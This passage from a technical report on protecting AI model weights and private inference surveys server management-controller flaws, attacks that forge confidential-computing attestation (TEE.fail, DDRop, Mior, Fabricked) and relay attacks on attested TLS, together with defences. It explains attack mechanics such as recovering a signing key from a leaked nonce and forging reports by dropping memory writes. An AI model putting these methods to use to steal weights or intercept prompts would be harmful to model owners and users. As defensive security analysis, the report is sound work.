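HPE responded quickly, although sources differ on the date. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2025) records a critical update for the Cray's BMC on 11 March, while Network World gives 20 March. NetApp (2025) could only advise customers to unplug the BMC's network port or restrict access to it with a firewall. Gigabyte published *AMI MegaRAC SPx Redfish Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2025) more than six weeks after AMI's fix and still said that updated firmware "will be available" on its product pages.

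Eclypsium published a detailed account about a week after AMI released the fix, so attackers could study the flaw while many customers had nothing to install. Eclypsium still had good reason to publish, because customers needed to know which network ports to close. But in a supply chain like this one, the usual practice of publishing once a fix exists protects customers of fast manufacturers much better than customers of slow ones.

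Servers can also stay vulnerable after an update is published. The Hacker News quotes Eclypsium's warning that installing AMI's update requires downtime, which owners of busy AI clusters have good reason to postpone. When CISA listed the flaw, three and a half months after AMI's fix, it gave US federal agencies three weeks to deal with it. SC Media reported that servers from one manufacturer, Quanta, still had another serious BMC flaw three years after its disclosure in 2019.

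### The 2026 survey

Moore's survey suggests that the Supermicro and AMI cases are not unusual. He reported 123 confirmed flaws in management devices from 31 manufacturers, 23 of them critical or high in severity. Most require a valid login, but he found four ways to get administrator access without one, in firmware from three suppliers.

He also scanned the internet and found 82,455 BMCs that anyone could reach. The scan covered other remote-management equipment too, so the table's counts include it.

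| | Public internet | Companies' internal networks |
|---|---|---|
| Devices examined | 125,430 | 130,448 |
| Open to takeover without a password, through flaws already known | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Open to takeover without a password, including the new flaws | 22.9% | 29.2% |
| Gave out a password hash to anyone who asked | 18.6% | 47.4% |

The last row reflects a design fault that researchers published in 2013. IPMI, an older standard for managing servers, requires the BMC to send a value computed from the user's password before the user has logged in. An attacker can test password guesses against this value on their own computer, where the BMC can't lock them out. Manufacturers can't remove the fault without departing from the standard, but administrators can often turn IPMI off.

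Moore's totals for the public scan include decoys that researchers set up to study attackers, which made up more than a fifth of the addresses. Without the decoys, the share of public devices open to takeover would be close to 30%, about the same as on internal networks. A separate count in July 2026 found far fewer exposed interfaces, 36,872 (Mitchell, 2026, *Researchers find 36,872 exposed server management interfaces*). The total evidently depends a good deal on how researchers search and what they count.

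None of these figures is specific to AI servers, and large cloud companies are unlikely to leave many BMCs open to the internet. The internal figures are more relevant to these companies because an intruder usually reaches a BMC from another compromised machine. But those figures come from a sample of companies whose networks may not resemble an AI developer's data centre. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* also withholds many technical details until manufacturers have had time to respond, so outsiders can't yet check all the findings.

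Moore did much of the work with AI models, including reading the firmware and testing possible flaws, and used 38 billion tokens in a month. Most of the leads were wrong, and checking them took a lot of effort. Even so, if one research project can find this many flaws, attackers presumably can too. Fixes, meanwhile, still have to pass from supplier to manufacturer to customer.

### Test keys and expired certificates

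Secure Boot on the main processor has also had problems with keys. The keys that can change its allow and deny lists depend on a platform key. AMI also supplies boot firmware, and its sample versions contained test platform keys, with labels such as "DO NOT TRUST", that manufacturers were supposed to replace with their own.

In July 2024, Binarly disclosed that almost 900 computer models, including some from Dell, Gigabyte, Intel and Supermicro, contained test keys that the manufacturers should have replaced. It named the problem PKfail. Someone had put one of the private keys in a public code repository in 2022, protected only by a four-character password. With that key and administrator rights on an affected machine, an attacker could get malware past Secure Boot. A remote verifier could still detect the problem, but only if someone had configured it to reject the test keys.

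Supermicro's BMCs had a similar weakness. Ivanov found that, as of September 2025, the root of trust on the X13SEM-F still used test keys to check parts of the firmware. Supermicro had replied to an earlier report by pointing out that a further check used its real keys. But the flaw in the update process was in that further check, which weakens Supermicro's reply.

Old keys can also cause problems. Most servers' Secure Boot lists contain certificates that Microsoft issued in 2011, which expired between June and October 2026. Servers kept working because boot firmware generally ignores the expiry date and still accepts software that Microsoft signed earlier. But a server without the 2023 replacement certificates can't accept additions to the deny list that Microsoft signs with its new key, so the next flawed bootloader that attackers discover could remain usable on that server indefinitely.

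A new GPU or network card may also contain start-up firmware signed only under a new certificate, which an older server will not run. The quickest way round this is to turn Secure Boot off, as with unsigned GPU drivers. Administrators who install the new certificates instead have to plan the change, because it alters the Secure Boot measurement in the TPM, and any secrets tied to that measurement must be resealed. Operators that use only their own certificates, as Cloudflare does, do not depend on Microsoft's certificate dates but have to manage their own.

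### Rented servers and the next tenant

Malicious BMC firmware that survives a disk wipe is especially dangerous when a cloud company rents the same physical server to successive customers. Eclypsium demonstrated this in 2019 with an attack it called Cloudborne. It rented a server from IBM's cloud, made a harmless change to the BMC firmware and returned the server. The change was still there when Eclypsium rented the same machine again. A malicious tenant could have left a back door and used it to steal data from a later customer. IBM responded by reinstalling the BMC firmware on every server before renting it out again.

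Reinstalling the firmware is good practice, but iLOBleed shows that an operator can't rely on the BMC to update itself. Something outside the BMC has to write to the flash chip, or at least check its contents afterwards. The operator also has to erase the BMC's accounts and settings. Moore found a flaw in one supplier's BMCs that let an administrator restore an unsigned settings file containing commands for the BMC to run at every start. These commands survived a factory reset, and the attack didn't require changing the firmware.

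A separate security chip, such as Google's Titan or Amazon's Nitro Security Chip, can stop many such changes before the next tenant arrives. Supermicro's experience suggests that if the chip reads the list of parts to check from the file it is checking, it must verify that list before using it. The chip must also ensure that every later stage, including the kernel, is checked.

Such a chip would not have stopped the AMI attack, because the vulnerable firmware was genuine and had the right signature. The best protection was a network that attackers couldn't reach. Cloudflare keeps its management networks closed to the outside world, and staff can reach each one only from within its own data centre. Moore recommends going further by putting each BMC on its own network segment, so that an intruder who takes over one BMC can't attack the rest. He also advises against letting a BMC share a network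 port with the main server, since rules written for the server's traffic may leave the BMC exposed.

Network isolation doesn't close the internal connection between the server and its BMC, and a tenant with full control of the operating system can use that connection. Moore says that companies renting out whole servers disable it for this reason. He ranks this second among his recommendations, after turning off IPMI.

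## DDRop, Mior and other attacks that forge attestation

A verifier may still notice when malicious BMC firmware changes the software on a server. Since 2025, several research teams have instead attacked the evidence the verifier relies on. They obtained valid attestation reports, on Intel and AMD servers, for software that the machine was not running.

DDRop and Mior, two attacks from autumn 2026, require very different access. To use DDRop, an attacker has to open the server and fit a small circuit board whose parts cost about $159. Mior needs only software, but the attacker must have as much control over the server as a cloud operator does.

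### What a forged report is worth

An attacker who can forge an attestation report can ask a key-release service for the key to the model weights. The service will log a successful check and send the key, whatever software the receiving machine is running. The machine can then save the decrypted weights to an ordinary disk. It can also collect prompts from every user whose device checks the report before sending anything.

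An attacker can forge a report by stealing the key that a processor uses to sign its reports. They can then sign any report on any computer, even one without protected memory. They can also make a genuine processor sign a false measurement. This works only on that machine, but it leaves no stolen key to revoke.

An attacker with one stolen key can forge reports that pass any verifier that accepts every genuine processor. Keysight (2025) explains that each Intel server has its own key, so a leak compromises the identity of only one machine. However, a verifier can't distinguish that machine's reports from those of a thief with its key. Security engineers call this "break once, run everywhere". Unless the verifier has a list of the particular processors it accepts, an attacker can buy a server of the same type, extract its key at home and pose as a new machine in the fleet, without touching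 the server that holds the weights.

### What server memory encryption leaves out

Memory encryption hides a confidential virtual machine's data, but the processor also needs to detect changes to the data and check its freshness, meaning that it is the latest version.

The early PC version of Intel's SGX protected up to 512 megabytes of memory against tampering and the replay of old data. Servers need to protect about a terabyte. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, point out that newer server designs dropped these guarantees to protect that much memory.

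Guaranteeing freshness takes extra storage and can require extra memory accesses. If the processor kept an eight-byte version number for every 64-byte block, a terabyte of memory would need about 125 gigabytes of version numbers. These wouldn't fit on the chip, so they would have to be stored in the same exposed memory and would need protection themselves. With a tree of hashes, like the one in Apple's public log, the processor would need to keep only the root, but each memory access could then require several more.

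Server memory encryption is also deterministic, which means the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. Suppose an observer sees 71 at an address, then 38, then 71 again. They can't decrypt either value, but they know the original data has returned.

### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

Three attacks in autumn 2025 used interposers on the wires between the processor and its memory. The first, Battering RAM, used a $50 device for DDR4, the older generation of server memory, to send the processor's requests to the wrong memory locations. According to The Hacker News (2025), this let the researchers read and write protected data on Intel machines. On AMD machines, it bypassed the fixes for BadRAM, an earlier attack by the same researchers, and let them put back doors into protected virtual machines. SecurityWeek reported that they expected a more advanced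 device to work on the newer DDR5 memory.

WireTap only observed memory traffic. Particle.news' *WireTap Attack Steals Intel SGX Attestation Keys via DDR4 Interposer* reports that the equipment costs under $1,000 and that extracting an Intel attestation key takes about 45 minutes.

The same group then built TEE.fail, which does this on DDR5 and so works on current servers. An earlier estimate had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000, using second-hand equipment, tweezers and simple soldering irons.

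TEE.fail exploits the way the processor signs a report. For each signature, the processor chooses a secret random number k. If d is the private key, h is the hash of the report, r is a public number derived from k, and n is a fixed modulus, the signature contains

s = (h + r·d) / k (mod n)

Everyone can see h, r and s. Anyone who also learns k can rearrange the formula to get the private key:

d = (s·k − h) / r (mod n)

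With the toy values n = 97, d = 12, k = 5, h = 41 and r = 20, the signature is s = 95. Someone who learns that k is 5 can compute 95·5 − 41 = 434, which leaves a remainder of 46 when divided by 97. The private key is 12, the only whole number below 97 that leaves the same remainder when multiplied by 20 and divided by 97.

The processor works through k in small pieces and reads a table entry from memory for each one. Because the encryption is deterministic, an attacker can use the interposer to recognise which entry the processor has read and recover k piece by piece. Chuang and colleagues needed to watch only one signing operation. The Intel machine they attacked had every update, and Intel's service rated it fully trusted.

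They also extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's newest processors, but they did not extract AMD's own attestation key. Those processors have a feature called ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted memory but does not stop someone tapping the wires from reading it.

The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside a laboratory, though a theft by this method might leave none.

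### GPU attestation after TEE.fail

A server with a confidential GPU sends one report from its processor and another from the GPU. Chuang and colleagues forged the processor's report with a stolen Intel key and presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own. They did not steal a key from an NVIDIA GPU or break the GPU's protection.

A fresh nonce wouldn't prevent this, because the attacker can pass it on to the other computer's GPU, which signs it as usual. The verifier normally relies on software inside the confidential virtual machine to confirm that the virtual machine is connected to the GPU that signed the report, and it uses the processor's report to check that software. If the processor's report is false, the GPU's report proves only that a genuine GPU exists somewhere.

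The researchers tested this on dstack, a toolkit from the private inference company Phala. An AI chat program and a coding tool both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no hardware protection. A user of such a service could therefore see two valid reports while the operator read every prompt. Model weights are in even more direct danger, because an attacker who has received the decryption key no longer needs a confidential GPU.

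### DDRop and the missing writes

TEE.fail could read what passed over the wires but couldn't change it. It also had to slow the memory to suit its old equipment, and someone might notice the slowdown. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an interposer that runs at DDR5's full speed and takes minutes to install. The parts cost $159 per device for a batch of ten, excluding labour and development. The team has published the designs, so a later attacker can skip most of the development.

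DDRop uses an interposer to make the memory module discard a write and to block the error message that would have alerted the processor. Suppose an address holds the value 27 and the processor replaces it with 58. If the module discards that write, the encrypted form of 27 stays in memory. When the processor next reads the address, it correctly decrypts 27 and cannot detect that the value is old.

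On Intel's TDX, the researchers used this to take control of the server's memory. Every virtual machine has page tables, which translate the addresses it uses into locations in physical memory. A hypervisor that edited these tables could give one virtual machine access to another's data, so TDX encrypts them and lets only Intel's signed module change them. The module starts each new table by filling it with empty entries. DDRop drops those writes, so the table keeps old data that the attacker has prepared. The attacker's own virtual machine can then reach any location in memory. De Meulemeester and colleagues say this step works every time.

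They used it in two ways. The first was to switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, which lets the hypervisor read its memory. The attacker can only replace the relevant setting with random-looking data, so each attempt has a 50% chance of success, and at least one of five attempts would succeed about 97% of the time. The hypervisor then copies the victim's memory and restores the original settings, and the victim's attestation still looks normal.

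The second demonstration forged an attestation report. The attacker starts a virtual machine containing a back door and replaces the measurement that TDX recorded at launch with that of an approved virtual machine. When the virtual machine requests a report, the processor signs the false measurement with its genuine key. To a key-release service, the report would appear to come from an up-to-date Intel processor running the approved loader.

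#### Integrity checks and AMD's processors

TDX has two integrity modes. The default, logical integrity, marks which memory belongs to protected virtual machines. The stronger one, cryptographic integrity, adds a checksum that depends on a secret key, so the processor can detect data written under the wrong key. Cryptographic integrity would stop the debug-mode attack, which corrupts settings encrypted under the victim's key.

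A checksum doesn't stop the forged report, because it can show that data is genuine but not that it is current. Old data still has the correct old checksum, since the processor wrote both. The attacker also changes the measurement of their own virtual machine, so the new data has the right key too.

The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop was the first attack to break the integrity of a fully updated TDX system, and that earlier attacks had only read data from such systems.

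DDRop is more limited against AMD's SEV-SNP. It can make a protected virtual machine continue with old data, even if the virtual machine's software has no flaw. For example, a program that had just withdrawn someone's access might keep using the earlier record that allowed it. This breaks SEV-SNP's protection against memory tampering, but De Meulemeester and colleagues describe forged attestation reports only for Intel.

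### Mior and AMD's ownership table

Guards might prevent DDRop, which requires physical access to the server, but they can't prevent Mior, which XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes as a software-only attack on SEV-SNP.

SEV-SNP tracks memory ownership in the Reverse Map Table, which also protects itself. But AMD's design has the security processor inside the chip fill in the table first, when it doesn't yet protect anything.

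Researchers have broken this start-up step repeatedly. In October 2025, *RMPocalypse* showed that an attacker could use a short gap in the protection to overwrite eight bytes of the table, which was enough to compromise the whole table and forge attestation values.

Fabricked, disclosed in April 2026, prevented the table from being written at all. Inside an AMD server chip, an interconnect carries data between the processor cores, memory and devices such as GPUs. The security processor sets and locks the routes to memory, while the motherboard manufacturer's boot firmware sets the routes to devices. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, found that the interconnect checked the device routes first. Malicious boot firmware could therefore send the security processor's writes to a device instead of memory. The table kept its initial zeros, and start-up continued as normal. Tom's Hardware's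 *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* gives the attack's success rate as 100%.

Mior also misdirects the security processor's writes, but it uses a different flaw. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the researchers redirected the writes to the memory of a graphics card they controlled. They believe the security processor reads its writes back to check them. The card returned the expected values, so the check passed while part of the real table remained empty. Supermicro's BMCs similarly let an attacker supply the evidence for a check, because they checked a firmware file with a list from that same file.

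The empty part included the entry that protects the table itself, so the hypervisor could rewrite the rest. The researchers turned on debugging for a confidential virtual machine that had forbidden it, and then read and changed its memory. This worked in all 1,000 attempts. In another test, they copied the measurement of a harmless virtual machine into a malicious one, and the security processor then signed reports that described the harmless one. Both tests worked with ciphertext hiding turned on.

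The evidence comes from a single processor, an EPYC 9135 of AMD's Zen 5 generation. The team considers the two previous generations potentially vulnerable but had no machine of either generation whose boot firmware it could change. The 1,000 successes show that the attack is reliable on that chip but are weak evidence about other models.

An attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the boot firmware, and a suitable device such as a graphics card. A cloud operator has all of these. A remote intruder would have more trouble on a server like Google's, where the Titan chip rejects boot firmware that Google hasn't signed. On a server whose BMC accepts altered boot firmware, an intruder who controlled both the BMC and the hypervisor might carry out the attack without entering the building.

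### SKYFALL

SKYFALL became public in the same week as Mior. It also lets a malicious hypervisor get secrets out of a confidential virtual machine, but it doesn't forge reports.

To save time, an AMD processor uses a short hash of an address to guess where the data is in its cache. Two addresses can share a hash, and *SKYFALL* shows that an attacker can use such a match to obtain data that the processor should withhold. When the hypervisor makes a virtual machine fail to start, some of the machine's saved state stays in the cache.

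The researchers recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine this way. To make the task easier, they had changed its kernel to pause while the key was in the processor's registers. They say a real attacker could instead use an existing technique to advance the virtual machine step by step until the key appears.

If the stolen key decrypts model weights, the loss could be as serious as one from a forged report. But to steal the key, the attacker needs a virtual machine that already holds it and has to time the attack correctly, whereas someone with a forged report can request the key.

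### Old firmware on AMD's security processor

AMD designed SEV-SNP to resist firmware rollback by using versioned keys, like those of Google's Titan chip. A processor running old firmware therefore can't sign a report that lists its firmware as the latest version.

The chip derives every version's key from one secret, the root seed, so this protection fails if someone obtains the seed. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) obtained it using only software on Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. They started from a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 without technical details. They installed old firmware to run their own code on the security processor. That code could not read the fuses that hold the secrets, but AMD had not properly blocked it from writing to fuses. They found two ways to recover the seed using these writes, and could then sign reports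 for any firmware version, including ones AMD had not yet released.

In August 2026, AMD published a bulletin on another flaw that Shen had reported. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) says that an attacker with physical access could run code on the security processor in server chips from Milan to the current generation. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-3033, August 2026* (2026) explains that AMD had fixed the flaw in 2024, but an attacker could bring it back by reinstalling older firmware. AMD released new firmware between November 2025 and April 2026. A marker in the attestation report now shows whether a machine has the fix.

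The first fix removed the flaw only from machines that kept the new firmware. Server owners also have to wait for their manufacturers to release updates. In its notice, Supermicro listed 40 boards or groups of boards that need an update and said it was still testing them.

### The attacks compared

| Attack and date of disclosure | Access needed | Cost of equipment | Products affected | Result | Fix |
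|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, September 2025 | Open server and control of its software | $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Reads and changes protected data; compromises attestation | None from AMD; Intel suggests stronger integrity checks on newer chips |
| WireTap, October 2025 | Open server | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Steals an attestation key | None planned |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Open server and control of its software | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Steals Intel attestation keys and other keys on AMD | None planned |
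| Fabricked, April 2026 | Hypervisor and boot firmware | None | AMD EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 | Forges reports; reads and changes memory | Firmware from late 2025 |
| Root seed theft, May 2026 | Host software and firmware | None | AMD EPYC Milan | Forges reports for any firmware version | None for a seed already stolen |
| Firmware rollback, August 2026 | Physical access | Not stated | AMD EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 | Runs code on the security processor | Firmware from late 2025 |
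| DDRop, September 2026 | One brief visit and control of the software | $159 | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Forges reports on TDX; makes AMD virtual machines use old data | None for the missing freshness |
| Mior, November 2026 | Hypervisor, boot firmware and a device such as a graphics card | No special equipment | AMD EPYC 9135 tested; two older generations possibly affected | Forges reports; reads and changes memory | Security firmware dated August; platform firmware planned for December |
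| SKYFALL, November 2026 | Hypervisor | None | AMD EPYC | Reads secrets | Microcode dated August; platform firmware planned for November |

### The dispute over physical attacks

Intel and AMD treat attacks like Fabricked and Mior as flaws in their products, but not attacks that use interposers. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) says the company won't release a fix for Battering RAM because the attack is outside SEV-SNP's published threat model, the list of attacks it is meant to resist. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the same about TEE.fail.

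Intel (2025) says that its server memory encryption provides limited confidentiality against someone with physical access and doesn't protect against the replay of old data. Intel didn't plan to register WireTap or Battering RAM as vulnerabilities, and it kept that position in its *TEE.fail* (2025). It adds that customers should understand how well the machines they rely on are physically protected.

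The researchers reply that customers buy confidential computing to keep their data from the cloud provider, and the provider owns the building. De Meulemeester and colleagues list people who could install an interposer, including technicians, contractors, someone who handles the server in transit, or a company acting under a government order. DDRop needs only one visit, after which the attacker can do everything remotely.

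According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel and AMD designed these protections for data centres whose operators look after physical security, but some services use them so that nobody has to trust the operator. Chuang and colleagues tested BuilderNet, a part of the Ethereum cryptocurrency system that handles millions of dollars a month and relies on TDX to keep operators honest. An operator with a stolen key could see confidential settings and trade ahead of other users without detection.

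The vendors published these limits, Intel as early as 2021. Their position is reasonable for a customer who trusts the cloud company but worries about other tenants or an administrator with a remote login. For a customer who wants to exclude the company itself, the researchers are right that the limits remove much of what the product appears to offer. AMD fixed the rollback flaw of August 2026 despite calling it out of scope. Firmware could fix that flaw, but the memory encryption engine is part of the chip, and Intel told Chuang and colleagues that microcode couldn't change it.

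Severity scores are also a poor measure of attacks on confidential computing. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) gives Fabricked 5.9 out of 10, partly because the attacker needs administrator privileges. Those privileges are hard to get on an ordinary server, but confidential computing is supposed to protect customers even from an attacker who has them.

### Patches, revoked keys, location checks and guards

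Patches work well against Fabricked and should work against Mior, provided that verifiers require them. AMD lists the minimum firmware value that a report should contain after the Fabricked fix. A verifier that requires at least this value will reject an unpatched server, and the versioned keys prevent the server from reporting a newer version unless someone has its root seed. A verifier that checks only the virtual machine's measurement will not detect that the server is unpatched.

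*Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Intel and AMD disclosed more than 200 flaws in November 2026 alone. They included critical ones in Intel's TDX software, and some fixes were still pending or unavailable. As with a flawed loader, a model's owner has to choose between using unpatched servers and doing without them. A patch could make Intel's module check each new page table for the change that DDRop exploits, but this would protect only one of the many kinds of write that an interposer can drop.

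Revocation can deal with a stolen key once someone knows about the theft. Each processor has its own key, so revoking one leaves the rest of the fleet working. But the thief's reports look genuine and the original server keeps running normally, so the owner may never find out. If a Milan processor's root seed has leaked, a firmware update can't restore trust, and verifiers have to reject that chip altogether. Revocation is even less useful against DDRop or Mior, because the attacker never takes the key and the processor itself signs the false measurement.

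Proof of a server's location is a defence against an attacker who buys a machine and extracts its key at home. Chuang and colleagues report that some services have begun to check whether a processor is in a known cloud data centre, or to accept only individual processors on an approved list. Intel suggests that owners use certificates to show which machines they control. Such checks would make a key from a privately bought server useless, which removes the "run everywhere" part of the attack.

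A list of approved processors is only as reliable as the company that compiles it, usually the cloud operator. It shows where a processor is supposed to be, but can't reveal an interposer that a technician has installed there or revoke access that the operator has misused. Location checks may also fail to rule out relays between genuine machines. Still, an approved list is probably the most useful quick measure for a model's owner, who deals with a known fleet and has no reason to send weights to a stranger's server.

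Guarded buildings are the main defence against interposers on current processors. Locks, cameras and a rule that nobody opens a server alone make it much harder for an attacker to get even brief access to the hardware. Inspecting servers on arrival, as Apple does, can catch a device added during shipping. These measures depend on whoever runs the building, so they protect least when a model runs on a customer's own premises or when a government orders the operator to cooperate. Removing that dependence would take different hardware, such as tamper-resistant accelerators or processors whose memory encryption includes freshness checks.

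Guards also do not stop Mior, so a well-protected building still needs current firmware. A key-release service can reduce the damage from either kind of forgery by sending the key only to listed processors that are due to restart. An attacker would then have to impersonate a particular server when it was due to restart, and a second request from the same processor would give the owner a reason to investigate.

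## Relay attacks that connect users to the wrong server

An attacker who can't forge an attestation report may be able to obtain a genuine one from a legitimate server and present it as their own. The user's device checks the report, finds nothing wrong and encrypts the user's prompt to the attacker's machine.

*Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) warned that a compromised machine could pass off another machine's properties as its own. In 2026, a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden in Germany showed that several designs still allow this, including Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast.

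### TLS and attested TLS

TLS is the protocol that encrypts most web connections. A connection begins with a handshake, in which the client and server agree on keys. Each side picks a secret number and sends the other a value computed from it.

For example, suppose both sides work with powers of 5 and keep only the remainder after division by 97. The client picks 3, computes 5³ and sends the remainder, 28. The server picks 4, computes 5⁴ and sends the remainder, 43. The client then computes 43³ and the server computes 28⁴, and both get 64. With numbers of realistic size, an eavesdropper who sees the two values sent can't work out the shared result.

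At this point the client doesn't know who has answered. The server therefore sends a certificate containing its public key and signs the handshake with the matching private key. Both sides derive further keys from the shared number and the messages so far and use those keys to encrypt the user's data.

An ordinary certificate shows whose server it is but not what software the server runs, so attested TLS adds an attestation report to the connection. The report has a field that the server's software can fill with any value before the processor signs the report. Developers use this field to tie the report to the connection, and relay attacks exploit a poor choice of value.

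### An honest server and an attacker in the middle

Suppose a phone is about to send a prompt to an honest server, and an attacker controls the network between them. The phone sends 28, as before. The attacker picks the secret number 2 and answers with 5², or 25, so the phone and the attacker share the number 8. The attacker also opens a connection to the honest server and shares the number 6 with it.

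The attacker passes the phone's random challenge to the honest server, which returns a genuine report containing it. The attacker hands this report to the phone. The phone confirms that the processor is genuine, the software is approved and the challenge is the right one. All of this is true of the honest server, but the phone encrypts its prompt with a key derived from 8, which it shares only with the attacker. The attacker reads the prompt, encrypts it again for the honest server and passes back the answer, so the user sees a normal reply.

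This is a relay attack. The phone could have detected it if the report had also contained a hash of the shared number, because the honest server would have hashed 6, while the phone's shared number was 8.

In a diversion attack, the attacker instead redirects the phone to a different machine that runs the approved software and supplies its own genuine report. That machine might be in the attacker's building, where they can open it and attach an interposer.

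### Seven ways to tie a report to a connection

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, looked for relay attacks with ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for ways to break it. The model's attacker can read, change and redirect every message on the network. The researchers also considered what happens if the attacker has the server's private TLS key. They asked ProVerif whether this rule always holds:

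If a client accepts report e on a connection with secret x, and a server issued e on a connection with secret y, then x = y.

In the example above, x is 8 and y is 6, so the rule fails. The researchers tested the rule at three levels. The secret is the shared number at level 1, the key that encrypts the client's last handshake message at level 2, and the key that encrypts the client's data at level 3. A design that passes one level also passes those below it.

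*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) gives results for seven choices of value, all for reports that the server sends during the handshake. The "early exporter" in the table is a value that both sides compute from the client's opening message.

| Value in the report | Where developers used it | Highest level passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Random number from the client's opening TLS message | Private Processing, first design | None |
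| 2. Separate random challenge for attestation | No product named | None |
| 3. Early exporter | No product named | 1 |
| 4. Server's public key | No product named | None |
| 5. Challenge and early exporter | No product named | 1 |
| 6. Challenge and server's public key | Contrast, Cocos AI, Private Processing's updated design | None |
| 7. Challenge, public key and early exporter | An early internet standards draft | 1 |
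| The researchers' own proposal | None yet | 2 |

If a report contains only a random number, an attacker can relay it without stealing anything, as in the example. A report that includes the server's public key is harder to misuse, because the phone requires whoever answers to sign with the matching private key, which the attacker would first have to steal.

This second case is arguably still a flaw, even though a stolen private key defeats ordinary TLS too. Customers pay for attestation as an additional protection, and under these designs it adds none once the key is stolen. If the report depended on the secrets of the particular connection, a thief with the key still couldn't produce a matching report.

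The key can be exposed if a bug in the server's software leaks it, or if another system supplied it and kept a copy. Sardar and colleagues also point out that poor random numbers can make a key guessable. They cite a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, in which an instruction for generating random numbers could signal success while returning values that weren't random enough. They don't claim that this flaw exposed the key of any particular product.

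The results are strong evidence about the designs. A computer security conference accepted the relay paper after peer review, and the researchers report that several participants in internet standards work reproduced the findings. The model covers only the usual arrangement, in which the server proves its identity and the client doesn't. The researchers haven't released their exploit and say they took no data from any real system, so it is less certain how hard the attack would be against a running service, particularly where it requires a stolen key.

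### WhatsApp messages in Private Processing

Private Processing can summarise a user's unread WhatsApp messages and suggest wording for replies. The model therefore processes messages that end-to-end encryption normally keeps from Meta. It runs in confidential virtual machines, and the phone checks their attestation over attested TLS before it sends anything. As with Apple's service, an outside relay hides the phone's IP address.

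A successful attack would expose the messages in a request and the model's answer, which the attacker could also alter. It wouldn't expose chats that the user never sent to the AI. Hiding the user's address makes it harder to single out one person. However, Meta's gateway sits between the outside relay service and the virtual machines, so a Meta insider or an intruder who controlled it would be well placed for the attack. The system is supposed to protect against both.

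Sardar (2026) says in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* that Meta's first design used method 1. Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's Private Processing without finding the relay attack. One of its staff told Sardar that the review hadn't used formal methods, which helps explain why experienced reviewers missed the attack.

By September 2026, Meta had updated its specification to use method 6. This is an improvement because an attacker now also needs the server's private key. Sardar and colleagues still consider the system vulnerable, and they record no response from Meta beyond the new specification. Their analysis is based on Meta's published design, and they do not report that anyone's WhatsApp messages were intercepted.

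### CVE-2026-33697 and the developers' fixes

CVE-2026-33697 is an entry for Cocos AI, a platform on which several parties can compute with sensitive data. News reports such as SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) linked it to Private Processing and Contrast, which the researchers say have the same weakness. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697* lists Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected and says that an attacker must first extract the server's temporary TLS key, through physical access or an advanced attack on the processor.

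Sardar's team reported the flaw in October 2025. Cocos AI publicly acknowledged it in *TLS and TEEs* the following February and set out a plan for repairs. In August 2026, Cocos AI disclosed two more serious flaws in its attested TLS. One let a client accept an AMD report even when the field that ties the report to the connection was empty. None of the seven methods protects a client with that flaw.

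CVE-2026-33697, the Cocos AI flaw, has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, against 5.9 for Fabricked, the attack on AMD's start-up process. Sardar and colleagues conclude from such comparisons that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The scores do little to support this, because Fabricked breaks the processor's protection directly, whereas an attacker exploiting the Cocos AI flaw must first obtain the key by some other means.

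Contrast has its own entry, CVE-2026-100835, with a score of 7.4. Contrast runs customers' programs in confidential virtual machines, and its Coordinator component checks each program's attestation before giving it credentials. OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026) explains that older versions accepted a valid report with the right measurements from any machine. An attacker had to intercept network traffic and either forge reports or extract secrets from one suitable machine in their physical possession. They could then pose as the Coordinator or as a customer's program. If that program served an AI model, the attacker could receive prompts or the key to the weights.

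The description implies that version 1.16.0 ties attestation to particular machines, so secrets from a privately bought server would no longer be enough. Sardar and colleagues still listed Contrast as vulnerable in September, presumably because its reports still don't depend on the connection's secrets. Privasys, another affected developer, changed the protocol instead. On 4 September it moved attestation in two of its TLS libraries from during the handshake to after it.

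### SEAT and attestation after the handshake

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, has set up a working group called Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) to work on this problem. According to *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* (Sardar, 2026), SEAT is the first IETF working group with formal analysis in its charter.

The group has competing proposals. In the one Sardar favours, the client and server first complete an ordinary handshake. Both then compute a value from the finished connection's secrets, and the server puts its value in the report. In the earlier example, the honest server would use a value based on 6 and the phone would expect one based on 8. The phone would reject the report even if the attacker had stolen the server's TLS key, because the honest server would never issue a report for the attacker's connection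 to the phone.

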